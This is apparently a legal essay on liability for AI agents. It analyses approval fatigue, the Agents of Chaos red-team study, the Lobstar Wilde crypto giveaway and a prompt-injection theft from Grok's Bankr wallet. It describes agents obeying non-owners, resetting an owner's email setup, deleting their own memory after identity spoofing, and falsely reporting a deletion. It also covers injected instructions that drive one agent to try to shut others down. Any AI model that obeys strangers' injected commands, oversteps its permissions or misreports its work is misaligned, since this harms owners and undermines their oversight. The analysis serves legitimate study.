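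This test does not depend on what the managers believed, so it resembles Lord Mance's reasonable-trader test more than the *Quoine* majority's focus on what the programmer knew. It is somewhat artificial, because six of the ten managers did not know about the extra money until Citibank asked for it back, and the others had nothing to gain by asking questions. The court dealt with this by imagining an investor who could prevent a loss by calling.

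The result was less certain than it may look now. Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the opinion, disclosed that he and a colleague had first planned to refer the question to New York's highest court. Park (2022), concurring in *In re Citibank*, treated the case as much easier, reasoning that a narrow exception did not displace the commonsense rule that people must return money they receive by mistake.

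Leval added, speaking only for himself, that discharge for value should not cover a payment that nobody intended to make. Suppose a payment company's AI agent confuses two account numbers and sends $6,000 of the company's own money to the timber merchant, whom the furniture maker happens to owe $6,000. The merchant can probably keep the money if its invoice is overdue and nothing looks suspicious, but must return it if the invoice is not due for six months. On Leval's view, the payment company would recover the money in both cases, because it never meant to pay that debt.

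After the 2021 ruling and before the appeal was decided, banks in Citibank's position began adding clauses to loan agreements that required lenders to return mistaken payments, according to Loeb & Loeb (2022). A company that lets an AI agent pay its suppliers could ask them to agree to a similar clause.

### When an approver is to blame

The courts had to decide who got the money, not whether Ravi, Raj or Fratta had been negligent, but their findings allow a rough judgment about negligence. The intended interest payment would also have sent money out of the bank, so Raj would presumably have seen the same warning on the screen if Ravi had filled in all three fields correctly. A warning that appears whether or not anything is wrong gives an approver no reason to stop. Showing the amount about to leave the bank would have cost little compared with an $894 million mistake, so by Hand's test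 Citibank would struggle to justify leaving it out.

The screen the approvers saw was easy to misunderstand. Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan* describes a Flexcube screen on which the user "clearly directs" the principal to an internal account, which seemed to confirm what the approvers already believed. But the manual was explicit that all three fields mattered, and looking it up would have taken minutes. This is the best argument against the approvers, and it applies most strongly to Raj and Fratta, whose task was to check someone else's work. In their defence, when three people at different levels of seniority share the same wrong belief about a program, poor training is the more likely cause, and the bank was responsible for training them.

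Time pressure is a weaker excuse. Both reviews and the release took little more than fifteen minutes, but the findings contain no evidence that anyone had to hurry. A message that afternoon had given the closing date as that day or the next. The furniture maker's finance manager would have a better excuse if her agent held thirty payments until five minutes before the bank's daily deadline.

Each of the three could also have refused, which counts against them. But the power to refuse is of little use to someone who sees no reason to use it, and it is even less useful if an employer penalises people for refusing, for example by ranking staff on how quickly they clear an agent's requests.

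The approvers were probably careless not to consult the manual, but Citibank seems more at fault. It had staff enter a full repayment of the loan to pay some interest, and relied on three fields to keep the rest of the money in the bank. Its chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and pointed to manual processes that needed automating, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*.

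The six-eye procedure was also weak because each person passed on a conclusion along with the transaction. Fratta received an email saying that the principal was set to wash and replied that it was going to wash. A second or third reviewer adds little protection if they all start from the same belief. Amazon's peer-review rule could fail in the same way.

### Approval before the act and acceptance afterwards

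Approving a purchase in advance normally binds the company even if the approver didn't understand what she was approving, as when the finance manager confirmed the thirty payments without reading them. The law is stricter about confirmation after the event. If the agent has already bought the timber without authority, her click can bind the company only as a ratification, which normally requires knowledge of the material facts.

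Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a model jury instruction, quotes a 1959 decision that explains why ratification requires knowledge of the facts. Ratification is "essentially a matter of assent", and a person cannot assent to facts they do not know. The decision holds that this knowledge is necessary whether the ratification is express or implied, so clicking a button marked "I approve" does not make up for missing information.

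Suppose the agent that misread "100 mm" has already ordered 100 sanders for $40,000, exceeding its authority. It then displays "Order 4471 placed. Confirm?" and the finance manager clicks yes. Her click probably does not ratify the order, because she knew that an order existed but not its quantity or price, which are plainly material. The seller might still win on another ground, such as apparent authority or the rules on automated orders.

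Her position is worse if the screen showed the quantity and price and she clicked without reading them. Under the Restatement, a person who ratifies an act without knowing the material facts can escape the ratification only if they were unaware that they lacked this knowledge. Someone who knowingly skips the details and confirms anyway may have accepted the risk. The seller would also have evidence that she did know the details, since courts can infer knowledge from what was in front of her.

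Citibank's emails show how little a later confirmation may mean. Shortly after 6 p.m. on the day of the payment, Raj told the team that the principal was set to wash and that the investors had received their interest. A manager who wrote back "approved" would have been approving a transaction that had not taken place. Signed records of consent, such as those Google's payment protocol produces, can prove that a person confirmed something, but not that they understood it.

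### How carefully people review an agent's requests

An AI agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day, far more often than a bank sends out $900 million. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Claude Code is the company's agent for writing software and running commands.

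Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. This does not prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If only one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent.

A controlled study with 1,053 paid professional testers gives better evidence. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing that they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused.

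The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the drop, but people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth request. Anthropic does not report whether it assigned the early and late requests at random.

The testers also had less to lose than a developer working on a real database, so the study may underestimate how carefully people protect their own systems. Anthropic had a reason to publish unflattering figures about human reviewers, since it was explaining why it would replace most permission requests with an automated reviewer. That reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

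Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of sessions with the automated reviewer. Users generally choose which mode to work in, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different kinds of work. The comparison is weak evidence that the automated reviewer is safer, but it shows that serious harm got past human approvers.

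The 13.6 percent figure also gives a sense of what a procedure like Citibank's might achieve. If three people each had that chance of catching a dangerous command, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would catch it is

1 − (1 − 0.136)³ ≈ 0.355,

or a little over a third. If they all share the same misunderstanding, the chance stays at 13.6 percent however many of them there are. These numbers come from software testers and do not describe bank staff, but the effect of shared beliefs is the same.

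People seem to review a few substantial decisions more carefully than a stream of small ones. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Some of them probably wanted a different design rather than spotted a danger. Still, the figure supports the furniture maker's policy of referring only large payments and new commitments to its finance manager.

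These findings matter in law because they affect what a careful deployer should expect. A company that points to its approval step as a safeguard will have to explain why it relied on a step that people so often click through. The approver will cite the same figures to show that most people would have missed the command too. That evidence helps the approver but is not a complete defence, because common practice can fall short of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found tug owners at fault for not carrying working radios, even though few tugs had them.

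Switching to an automated reviewer leaves no human approver to hold responsible. When such a reviewer misses a dangerous command, as Anthropic's did 116 times in the study, any fault must lie with the people who built, configured or deployed the system. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the study if such reviews are rare enough that the approver has not already clicked through fifty others.

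### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate an automated system can protect its reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over the system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing into the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank and were misled. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe involved in the accident. Early headlines nevertheless blamed "human error", referring to the operators and not the people who designed the control room.

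Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the vehicle's built-in emergency braking. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver, who had been looking down before the crash, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. There was some basis for blaming the driver, but the job required constant attention to a system that seldom needed help, and aviation research cited by Elish finds that people are bad at sustaining such attention.

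Some failures do not produce a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software fault caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses. Its operators could not have known about the overdoses from the display, and months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known. Elish is also writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so these examples do not show that courts make the same mistake.

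Citibank's approvers only partly fit the idea. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, Raj had to act on a display that left out the most important fact. But the approvers chose the settings that Flexcube applied, so they had more control than the operators Elish describes. The bank also could not have avoided the loss by blaming them. Amazon's "user error" explanation for the Kiro outage is a closer match if the engineer was using permissions that someone else had defined.

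A serious reply to Elish is that a person who accepts final authority over an act, and can really stop it, should answer for it. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation, and courts have consistently upheld this. Otherwise, approvers could accept the salary and status of being a safeguard and blame the software whenever the safeguard failed. Holding them responsible also gives them a reason to complain about a bad screen before it causes harm. Instead of approving a payment on the basis of a one-line email, Fratta could have asked how much money would leave the bank. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

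The reply is convincing when the approver has real power to stop a payment. A finance manager deserves blame for approving a $48,000 payment if she can see that it has no purchase order, has time to look into it and can safely refuse. If she knows that she is approving payments without reading them, and that some may be large new purchases, she is closer to reckless than careless. The reply is much weaker if her screen shows only totals, though she might still be at fault for accepting that arrangement without objecting.

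A deployer can test in advance whether its approver catches bad requests. It could borrow the method of Anthropic's study and occasionally slip a harmless fake into the agent's requests, such as an invoice for goods that nobody ordered. If the finance manager catches most of the fakes, the company has good evidence that her approval is a real safeguard and that she can fairly answer for it. If she misses nearly all of them and the company changes nothing, it will find it hard to blame her the first time she approves a request that is actually harmful.

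## Agents that obey strangers: Lobstar Wilde and the Agents of Chaos study

An agent that answers public posts or shares a chat room receives requests from people with no authority over it. In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger its entire holding of a cryptocurrency. The same month, the Agents of Chaos study found that agents would hand over emails and disable their own software when asked by people who were not their owners. All of these agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging accounts.

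### A plea for 4 SOL

The trading agent, Lobstar Wilde, belonged to Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. According to ForkLog (2026), Pash gave it a wallet holding $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, on 20 February and told it to turn this into $1 million. Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, described a looser brief, to "be himself and have fun".

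For weeks before that, Pash had let the agent read and write but not spend money or talk to anyone else. He lifted these limits because "harmless is boring". Once the agent had an account on X, strangers created a cryptocurrency called LOBSTAR in its name. They gave the agent's wallet about 5 percent of all the tokens and a fee from every trade. When people begged in its replies, the agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent them the tokens and posted a mocking comment.

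On 22 February, a user called treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from "a lobster like you" and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent sent him everything it had, 52.4 million LOBSTAR.

Reports differ on what the tokens were worth. The agent's post put the gift at a quarter of a million dollars. ForkLog gives about $250,000 at the time of the transfer and $440,000 at publication. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000 at the time of the transfer, and Pash says $450,000. The price was moving quickly, so the higher figures may come from later in the day.

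All of these are paper values, meaning the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. Few buyers were waiting, so a large sale pushed the price down. Treasure David sold everything within about fifteen minutes and received roughly $40,000. A more patient seller might have got more, but Pash could not have sold the tokens for $450,000 that afternoon. The agent had also paid nothing for nearly all of them.

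### A decimal error or a forgotten balance

An X user called Branch suggested that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but had misread a number from the wallet software. According to ChainCatcher, it actually sent 52,439,283, about a thousand times as many. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports Branch's explanation as fact.

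Pash blames a crash that morning. The agent had stopped working because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit, and he had to start a new session. The agent's personality and notes survived in files, but its record of the wallet's balance was only in the old conversation. Pash told it to catch up by reading the old transcripts. It reconstructed its routine with beggars from them, but not the fact that it already held 52 million tokens. It then bought about $300 of LOBSTAR for treasure David, checked the balance after the purchase instead of before, and treated the whole balance as what it had just bought.

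Pash's explanation, that the agent mistook its whole balance for the tokens it had bought, fits the evidence better because it accounts for the agent sending everything it held. A misplaced decimal point would have produced that amount only by coincidence. Pash also had access to the agent's records, though he has not published enough of them for an outsider to check. If he is right, it would have appeared to the agent that it had bought LOBSTAR at around a thousandth of the market price, so a rule comparing the tokens with the money spent would have caught the error.

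The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), also an AI-generated entry, says the agent misinterpreted the plea. Neither explanation supports this. The agent chose the right person and roughly the right sum, but was wrong about how many tokens made up that sum.

Some people on X suspected a publicity stunt. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story*, reports that LOBSTAR's price jumped 32 percent. The agent earned a fee on every trade, and Pash wrote that its wallet ended the day with more than $300,000. The fees give Pash a possible motive, but they are weak evidence that he planned the transfer, and the reports contain nothing stronger. If he did stage it, there was no mistake to undo, and the people with a complaint would be traders who bought LOBSTAR because they believed the story.

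### What Pash had authorised

The transfer was a gift, so there was no bargain to enforce, but how much of it Pash had authorised still matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a government department whose agent may refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. If a citizen gets a refund within that limit by giving a false reason, the refund is still within the agent's actual authority. By the same reasoning, a $320 gift was within the authority Pash had delegated, even if the uncle did not exist, because Pash knew about the routine, found it amusing and had just told the agent to carry on.

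For the other 52 million tokens, the rules on mistaken payments that Citibank relied on would probably favour Pash, if he could find the man behind the username. Someone who asks for $320 and receives a thousand times as much can hardly believe that anyone meant to send it, though Treasure David could point to Pash's remark that he would provide whatever the agent wanted. Sikder found no sign that anyone had reversed the transfer.

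Pash was the agent's principal, deployer and configurer, and most of the loss was his own. He was running an old version of OpenClaw that apparently still had the bug that caused the crash. None of the reports mentions a cap on transfers. According to SolanaFloor, he had also advised other developers to shape an agent's personality and motives instead of telling it what not to do.

People may take silly risks with their own money, but if the wallet had held customers' money, Pash's account would have greatly helped the customers' lawyers. He writes that he knew what a reset erases and knew to check a balance before and after a transaction, "and I still had an oversight that cost real money". A customer's lawyer would call this reckless because Pash knew the danger and went ahead for entertainment. Pash would answer that he knew about the weakness in general but didn't have it in mind that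 morning, and if a court believed him, his fault would be negligence rather than recklessness.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

One accident cannot show how agents usually respond to strangers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examined this more systematically. The researchers ran six agents and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The timeline on the study's website (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026) runs from 2 to 22 February.

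Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with 20 gigabytes of storage and no access to anyone's personal computer. It could use email and the chat service Discord and run any command on its machine, in some cases with administrator rights. It could also rewrite any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6, the model involved in the PocketOS deletion.

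Every agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. The owner was therefore its principal, deployer and configurer. Anyone else in the chat, or anyone with the agent's email address, could also send it requests.

Agents of Chaos describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which an attack failed. These numbers don't give a failure rate, because the researchers needed only one example to show that a weakness existed and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They also gave the agents more freedom than a careful business would. The results are still relevant to what an owner should foresee, because they show what can happen.

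### Case Study #1: the secret and the email reset

Natalie, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash, asked it to keep a secret and emailed it a made-up password. Ash agreed, within limits, but then revealed in a public channel that a secret existed. Natalie asked it to delete the email.

Ash had no tool for deleting emails because its setup was incomplete. It suggested partial workarounds, and Natalie kept pressing. Ash then found that it could reset its whole email account from its own machine, and Natalie asked it to do so. Instead, Ash looked for alternatives and presented the reset again as a "nuclear" option. Natalie approved it, and approved it again when Ash asked for confirmation.

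The reset wiped the email setup on Ash's machine, leaving Ash without access to its mail. The original email containing the secret was still in the account at Proton, the email provider, but Ash reported that it had deleted the secret. Ash's owner, Chris, wrote "You broke my toy" and then reinstalled the software by hand. Shapira and colleagues write that Ash deleted the owner's "entire mail server", but by their own description it deleted only the local setup. Chris lost some working time but no mail.

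Ash was right to seek approval before doing something drastic, but it asked the wrong person. Natalie had no authority to approve damage to Chris's system, and Chris, who could have refused, did not know about the request. An approval step therefore needs a rule about whose approval counts, and Ash's setup evidently did not enforce one.

### When the agents complied and when they refused

Other agents needed less persuading. Natalie asked Mira and Doug, two agents belonging to a researcher called Andy, to list, create and transfer files on their machines. They did most of this, although none of it served Andy. Another researcher, Aditya, told Ash that time was running out and asked for a table of every email since the previous day. Ash supplied 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with Aditya, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails.

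The agent Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number in its owner's mailbox. When a researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it with the number and bank details included. (The owner and the details were fictional.)

One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and gave Ash orders. In the channel they had been using, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID number had not changed, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. This time Ash accepted the name as proof of identity, deleted its memory and settings files, and gave the researcher administrative access.

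Some of the agents' refusals were impressive. Ash rejected more than a dozen variations of an attack that used coded text, instructions inside an image and fake administrator tags. An agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even though Natalie presented it as a harmless technical challenge. After giving away the bank details, Jarvis refused to change the account number in the stored email, despite repeated arguments that it had the technical means. That refusal would matter to a business like the furniture maker, because changing a supplier's bank details is a common way to steal a payment.

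Mira and Doug also received an email from someone who claimed to be Andy and said that a thief had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account, and a thief in control of that account would have given the same reassuring answer.

The agents generally responded more to how suspicious a request looked than to who made it, but they did so inconsistently. When Natalie asked Mira and Doug separately to move a file, Mira did it and Doug refused, although they had the same owner and used the same model. Doug later warned Mira about the pattern, and Mira replied that it would stop complying with such requests. An owner who had tested only Doug would have thought the pair behaved better than they did.

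### Honest requests, false pleas and disguised commands

These cases differ in how much the person asking was to blame, which affects how much blame falls on the owner. The researchers did nothing wrong, since the owners had invited the attacks. It is less clear how to judge the same conduct toward a business that had not invited it.

Suppose the furniture maker's varnish supplier is unsure whether its latest invoice arrived. It gives its real name and asks the agent for a list of invoices received since yesterday. The agent sends the whole list, including a competitor's prices. The agent is a confused deputy here even though nobody tried to trick it. The supplier made an honest request and is hardly at fault. The furniture maker is at fault because it connected the agent to a full mailbox and let it answer anyone.

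Being honest about who you are does not excuse every request. Natalie never pretended to own Ash, but she approved a reset after Ash had called it "nuclear". An outsider who approved such a reset by a company's agent would know it was likely to damage the company's system, and would be at least reckless. An outsider who asks an agent to list some files can reasonably assume that it will refuse anything its owner has not allowed, but that assumption is a poor one after two warnings.

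A false plea contains a lie about the facts or about who is asking, like the impostor's use of the name "Chris". The intent to deceive makes the person asking much more culpable. The owner's fault depends on whether an easy check would have exposed the lie. Human clerks also believe false sad stories, and they are not always careless to do so. But Discord gives every account a permanent ID, and Shapira and colleagues point out that writing the owner's ID into Ash's instructions would have partly fixed the problem. A business that granted administrator powers on the basis of a display name would have little excuse.

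Pash says treasure David made up his story, though nobody seems to have checked. Even if it was a lie, it explains only the $320, and a true story about a sick uncle would have set off the same transfer. If treasure David knew the agent had sent him millions of tokens by mistake, his greater fault was selling them.

Prompt injection is a disguised command, like the hidden text in the copied timber invoice. In one case, a researcher, Negev, persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in memory. Negev could still edit the document, and added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. Negev also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed them from the server. Ash also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

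Someone who hides a command in this way usually knows that the owner would object, so the disguise is evidence of intent. It may also be evidence of a crime, an issue that the theft from Grok's Bankr wallet raises.

The owner has a better excuse when such a command fools the agent. A language model receives instructions and other text in the same stream, and Shapira and colleagues argue that this makes prompt injection a structural feature that nobody can simply fix. But this excuses only the deception. An owner who knows that an agent can be fooled has more reason to limit what it can do afterwards, such as Ash's power to remove people from the server.

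Blame therefore tends to shift from the owner to the person making the request as the deception becomes more elaborate. If an honest question is enough to cause harm, the harm is due almost entirely to the open access. If causing harm takes a hidden command, the attacker bears most of the blame, and the owner's share depends mainly on how much power the agent had.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

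Sometimes nobody lies or is obviously careless. The best-known argument that nobody is responsible in such cases comes from Matthias's 2004 paper on machines that learn, *The responsibility gap*. The argument can be set out in four steps.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
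2. The operator of an ordinary machine has control, because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs. Neither its operator nor its manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

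Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program since installation. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines and must therefore find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

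The third step fits OpenClaw agents only partly. Talking to an agent does not change its language model, but it can change the files that the agent reads at the start of each session. Lobstar Wilde rewrote the file describing its own character as it read books, and Pash traces the agent's routine with beggars to an essay on squandering wealth. Strangers can shape an agent's behaviour too, as Negev's constitution shows. These files are in ordinary language, so an owner can read and correct them, much like the older rule-based programs that Matthias thought people could still control. But the model remains opaque, and no owner could have predicted from the files that Mira would move Natalie's file and Doug would not.

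The usual reply to the first step is that *control* can mean control over a particular action or over the conditions that made it possible. Pash did not choose to send 52 million tokens, but he chose to connect the agent to a wallet and to the public. He had kept it away from both for weeks, which shows that he could have chosen otherwise. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) observes that organisations decide whether to deploy a system and how much authority to give it. On this view, deploying an agent and granting it permissions are acts of control, and people can answer for making those choices badly.

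One of Matthias's own examples supports the reply. He accepts that someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is fully responsible, although nobody controls exactly where a flame spreads. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias would say that everyone knows what candles do, whereas a learning machine may do something entirely new. So the reply works when the general type of harm was foreseeable, even if the particular event was not. That includes a payment agent sending the wrong amount, or an agent with unrestricted commands breaking its own machine.

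The reply is weaker for people who do not understand what they are deploying. Pash points out that he could read the error message and work around it, while someone unfamiliar with these systems might not know that a reset erases anything. The software's maker would be more at fault if it gave no warning. Matthias allows for this in a footnote, which says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers. This is a large exception, because much of negligence law is about selling, installing or using something without proper care.

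Choosing to deploy an agent does not make someone culpable for everything that follows. A business might test its agent thoroughly, limit its permissions, check the identity of everyone who gives it orders and still suffer a freak accident for which nobody is to blame. The same is true of many accidents that don't involve AI. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of anyone, and says that society bears the cost. Even when nobody is at fault, rules for allocating losses can settle who pays. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is.

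### Whether anyone can be held to account

Shapira and colleagues conclude that responsibility for what agents do is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". They ask who was at fault in Case Study #1 and leave the question open, listing five candidates: Natalie, Ash, Chris, the developers of OpenClaw and the company that trained the model.

The claim about attribution seems too strong for that case. Ash cannot be legally at fault. Natalie knowingly approved the damage, and Chris let anyone give orders to an agent that could run commands without restriction. If nobody had consented to the experiment, these facts would be enough to hold Natalie mainly responsible for the cost of reinstalling the software, with a smaller share for Chris. The case against the two companies would need more evidence, such as what OpenClaw's default settings were and whether its developers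 had warned about them. Blame is harder to divide when several people are partly at fault, but courts regularly do it.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes a version of the gap argument that depends on the number of parties involved. Users, developers, deployers and outsiders each lack complete control over an agent, so it is hard to blame any one of them. But fault has never required complete control. The owner of the *Anna C* was at fault without controlling the men who moved the barge's lines. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a more practical worry, that responsibility may be spread so thinly that it loses its force. If five parties each expect to pay a fifth of a small loss, none of them may bother to prevent it.

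Legal writers also disagree about who should bear most of the responsibility. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the whole chain of services. *Delegation Rights* (2026) assigns responsibility to the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the particular risk. It would hold the agent's provider responsible if the agent acted outside its scope, and the account holder responsible if they knowingly overrode a required warning. The second rule is better because it gives the duty to someone who can act on it. For example, an ordinary user cannot fix a memory fault in OpenClaw but can decide not to give the agent $50,000.

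The claim about enforcement has more support. Nobody in the study tried to recover a loss, but several of the behaviors it documented would make recovery difficult. An agent that identifies people by their display names may leave its owner with no reliable record of who gave an order. Ash reported deleting a secret that it had not deleted, so its reports would be poor evidence. When agents pass instructions to one another, as Ash did with the constitution, an injured person may have to trace the harm through several owners. Anyone could watch Treasure David sell his tokens on a public blockchain, but a username and a wallet address are not enough to serve him with a lawsuit.

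Better records would solve part of this. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that logs can show what each party contributed to an outcome, but that people must still make and document decisions about authority and foreseeability before they deploy an agent. Chris could have done this with one line in Ash's setup allowing only his Discord ID to authorise a destructive command. Like the written rules in the PocketOS case, the line might not have stopped the agent. But if Ash had shown Natalie that rule before the reset, an outsider in her position could hardly have claimed to think they were allowed to approve it.

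## The theft from Grok's Bankr wallet: manipulation that used a careless grant

On 4 May 2026, an attacker took 3 billion cryptocurrency tokens from a wallet assigned to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers publicly on the social network X when users tag its account. Unlike the researchers who attacked Ash, this attacker had no invitation from the owner. The wallet came from Bankr, a company whose program Bankrbot makes cryptocurrency transactions for people who ask in ordinary language. The attacker got Grok to decode a scrambled message, Grok's public answer contained a payment order, and Bankrbot carried it out.

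The attacker plainly deserves most of the blame. It is harder to say how much the two companies whose systems made the theft possible deserve, and whether either should pay for what the attacker kept.

### How a puzzle became a payment

Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its service, and it had created one for Grok's. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* reports that the wallet could at first make only limited transfers.

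A Bankr Club Membership NFT removed that limit. An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a unique entry on a blockchain. A wallet that held this one could use all of Bankr's tools, including one that sent tokens without anyone confirming the transfer.

The attacker then posted an encoded message on X. Grok translated it into plain English in a public reply that also tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB, a token traded on the Base blockchain, to the attacker's address. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes.

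Reports disagree about how the membership token got into Grok's wallet. BeInCrypto and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* say the attacker sent it as a gift. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* says the attacker noticed that the wallet already held one. The blockchain records every transfer, so an investigator could settle this. A gift would show planning, and would also mean that Bankr let a stranger expand the powers of someone else's wallet by sending it a token.

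The tokens' value is also uncertain. BeInCrypto and John put it at about $174,000 when the tokens left the wallet, CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database uses $200,000. The headlines also overstate how certain it is that the message was in Morse code. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated entry, states this as fact. CryptoSlate also reports it, but the attacker's post vanished before anyone saved it, and CryptoSlate relied on other people's descriptions.

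0xDeployer said that 80 percent of the funds came back and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. CryptoSlate describes the part the attacker kept as an informal "bug bounty", the reward that companies pay to people who report security flaws. A group called the DRB Task Force rejects that description and calls the episode theft. It says the attacker offered to return the money only after the community found out his personal details.

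### The confused deputy

Prompt injection usually involves one program, like the agent that paid the copied timber invoice, but this theft involved two. Grok treated the message as a puzzle to solve, an ordinary request for a chatbot, and may never have followed the payment order in it. Bankrbot followed the order, but only after Grok had posted it in readable form under its own name.

Grok answers strangers and Bankrbot acts on requests from account holders, and each did what its makers had designed it to do. The theft was possible because Bankrbot took anything Grok posted as what the wallet's owner wanted. It is as if someone opened a bank account in your name and told the bank to obey whatever you said aloud, even when you were reading out a stranger's note.

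Norm Hardy, a programmer, named this kind of failure in a short 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*. His example came from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could choose the file where it wrote its debugging notes. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to a protected directory so it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

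One customer told the compiler to write its debugging notes to the billing file. The customer had no right to touch that file, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to it. The compiler could, so it overwrote the bills. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and could not keep track of which one it was using for a given task.

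Grok's position was similar. Its account had the power to move the wallet's tokens, and strangers supplied the material for its posts. Bankrbot correctly confirmed that the order came from Grok's account, but this didn't show whether a stranger was behind it.

Hardy's remedy was a *capability*, an unforgeable key that both identifies a thing and proves the right to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a key to the billing file, which the customer did not have. Bankr could have done something comparable by requiring the owner to sign each payment separately, so that a public post alone could not authorize one. The remedy is harder to apply inside a language model. The compiler received the file's name in a separate field, and the operating system could have attached the customer's permissions to that field. Grok's reply mixed the stranger's words with the model's own, with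 nothing to mark which were which.

### What each party controlled and knew

Bankr made nearly all the decisions that allowed a post to trigger a payment. It created the wallet without being asked, decided that a membership token would expand what the wallet could do, and wrote the software that picked instructions out of public replies. Bankr says it "doesn't custody" the wallet or hold its keys, but BeInCrypto also reports that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. Both statements can be true if a separate service stored the key and acted on Bankr's request. Whether or not Bankr held the key, it chose which messages would lead to a signature.

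Bankr also knew about the danger. 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. Bankr then rewrote the agent and left the block out. Bankr would be more culpable if an earlier theft had prompted the block, but the published accounts establish only that the block existed and what it was for. Forgetting the block during the rewrite would be negligent, while launching the new version after an engineer had noticed the gap would be closer to reckless.

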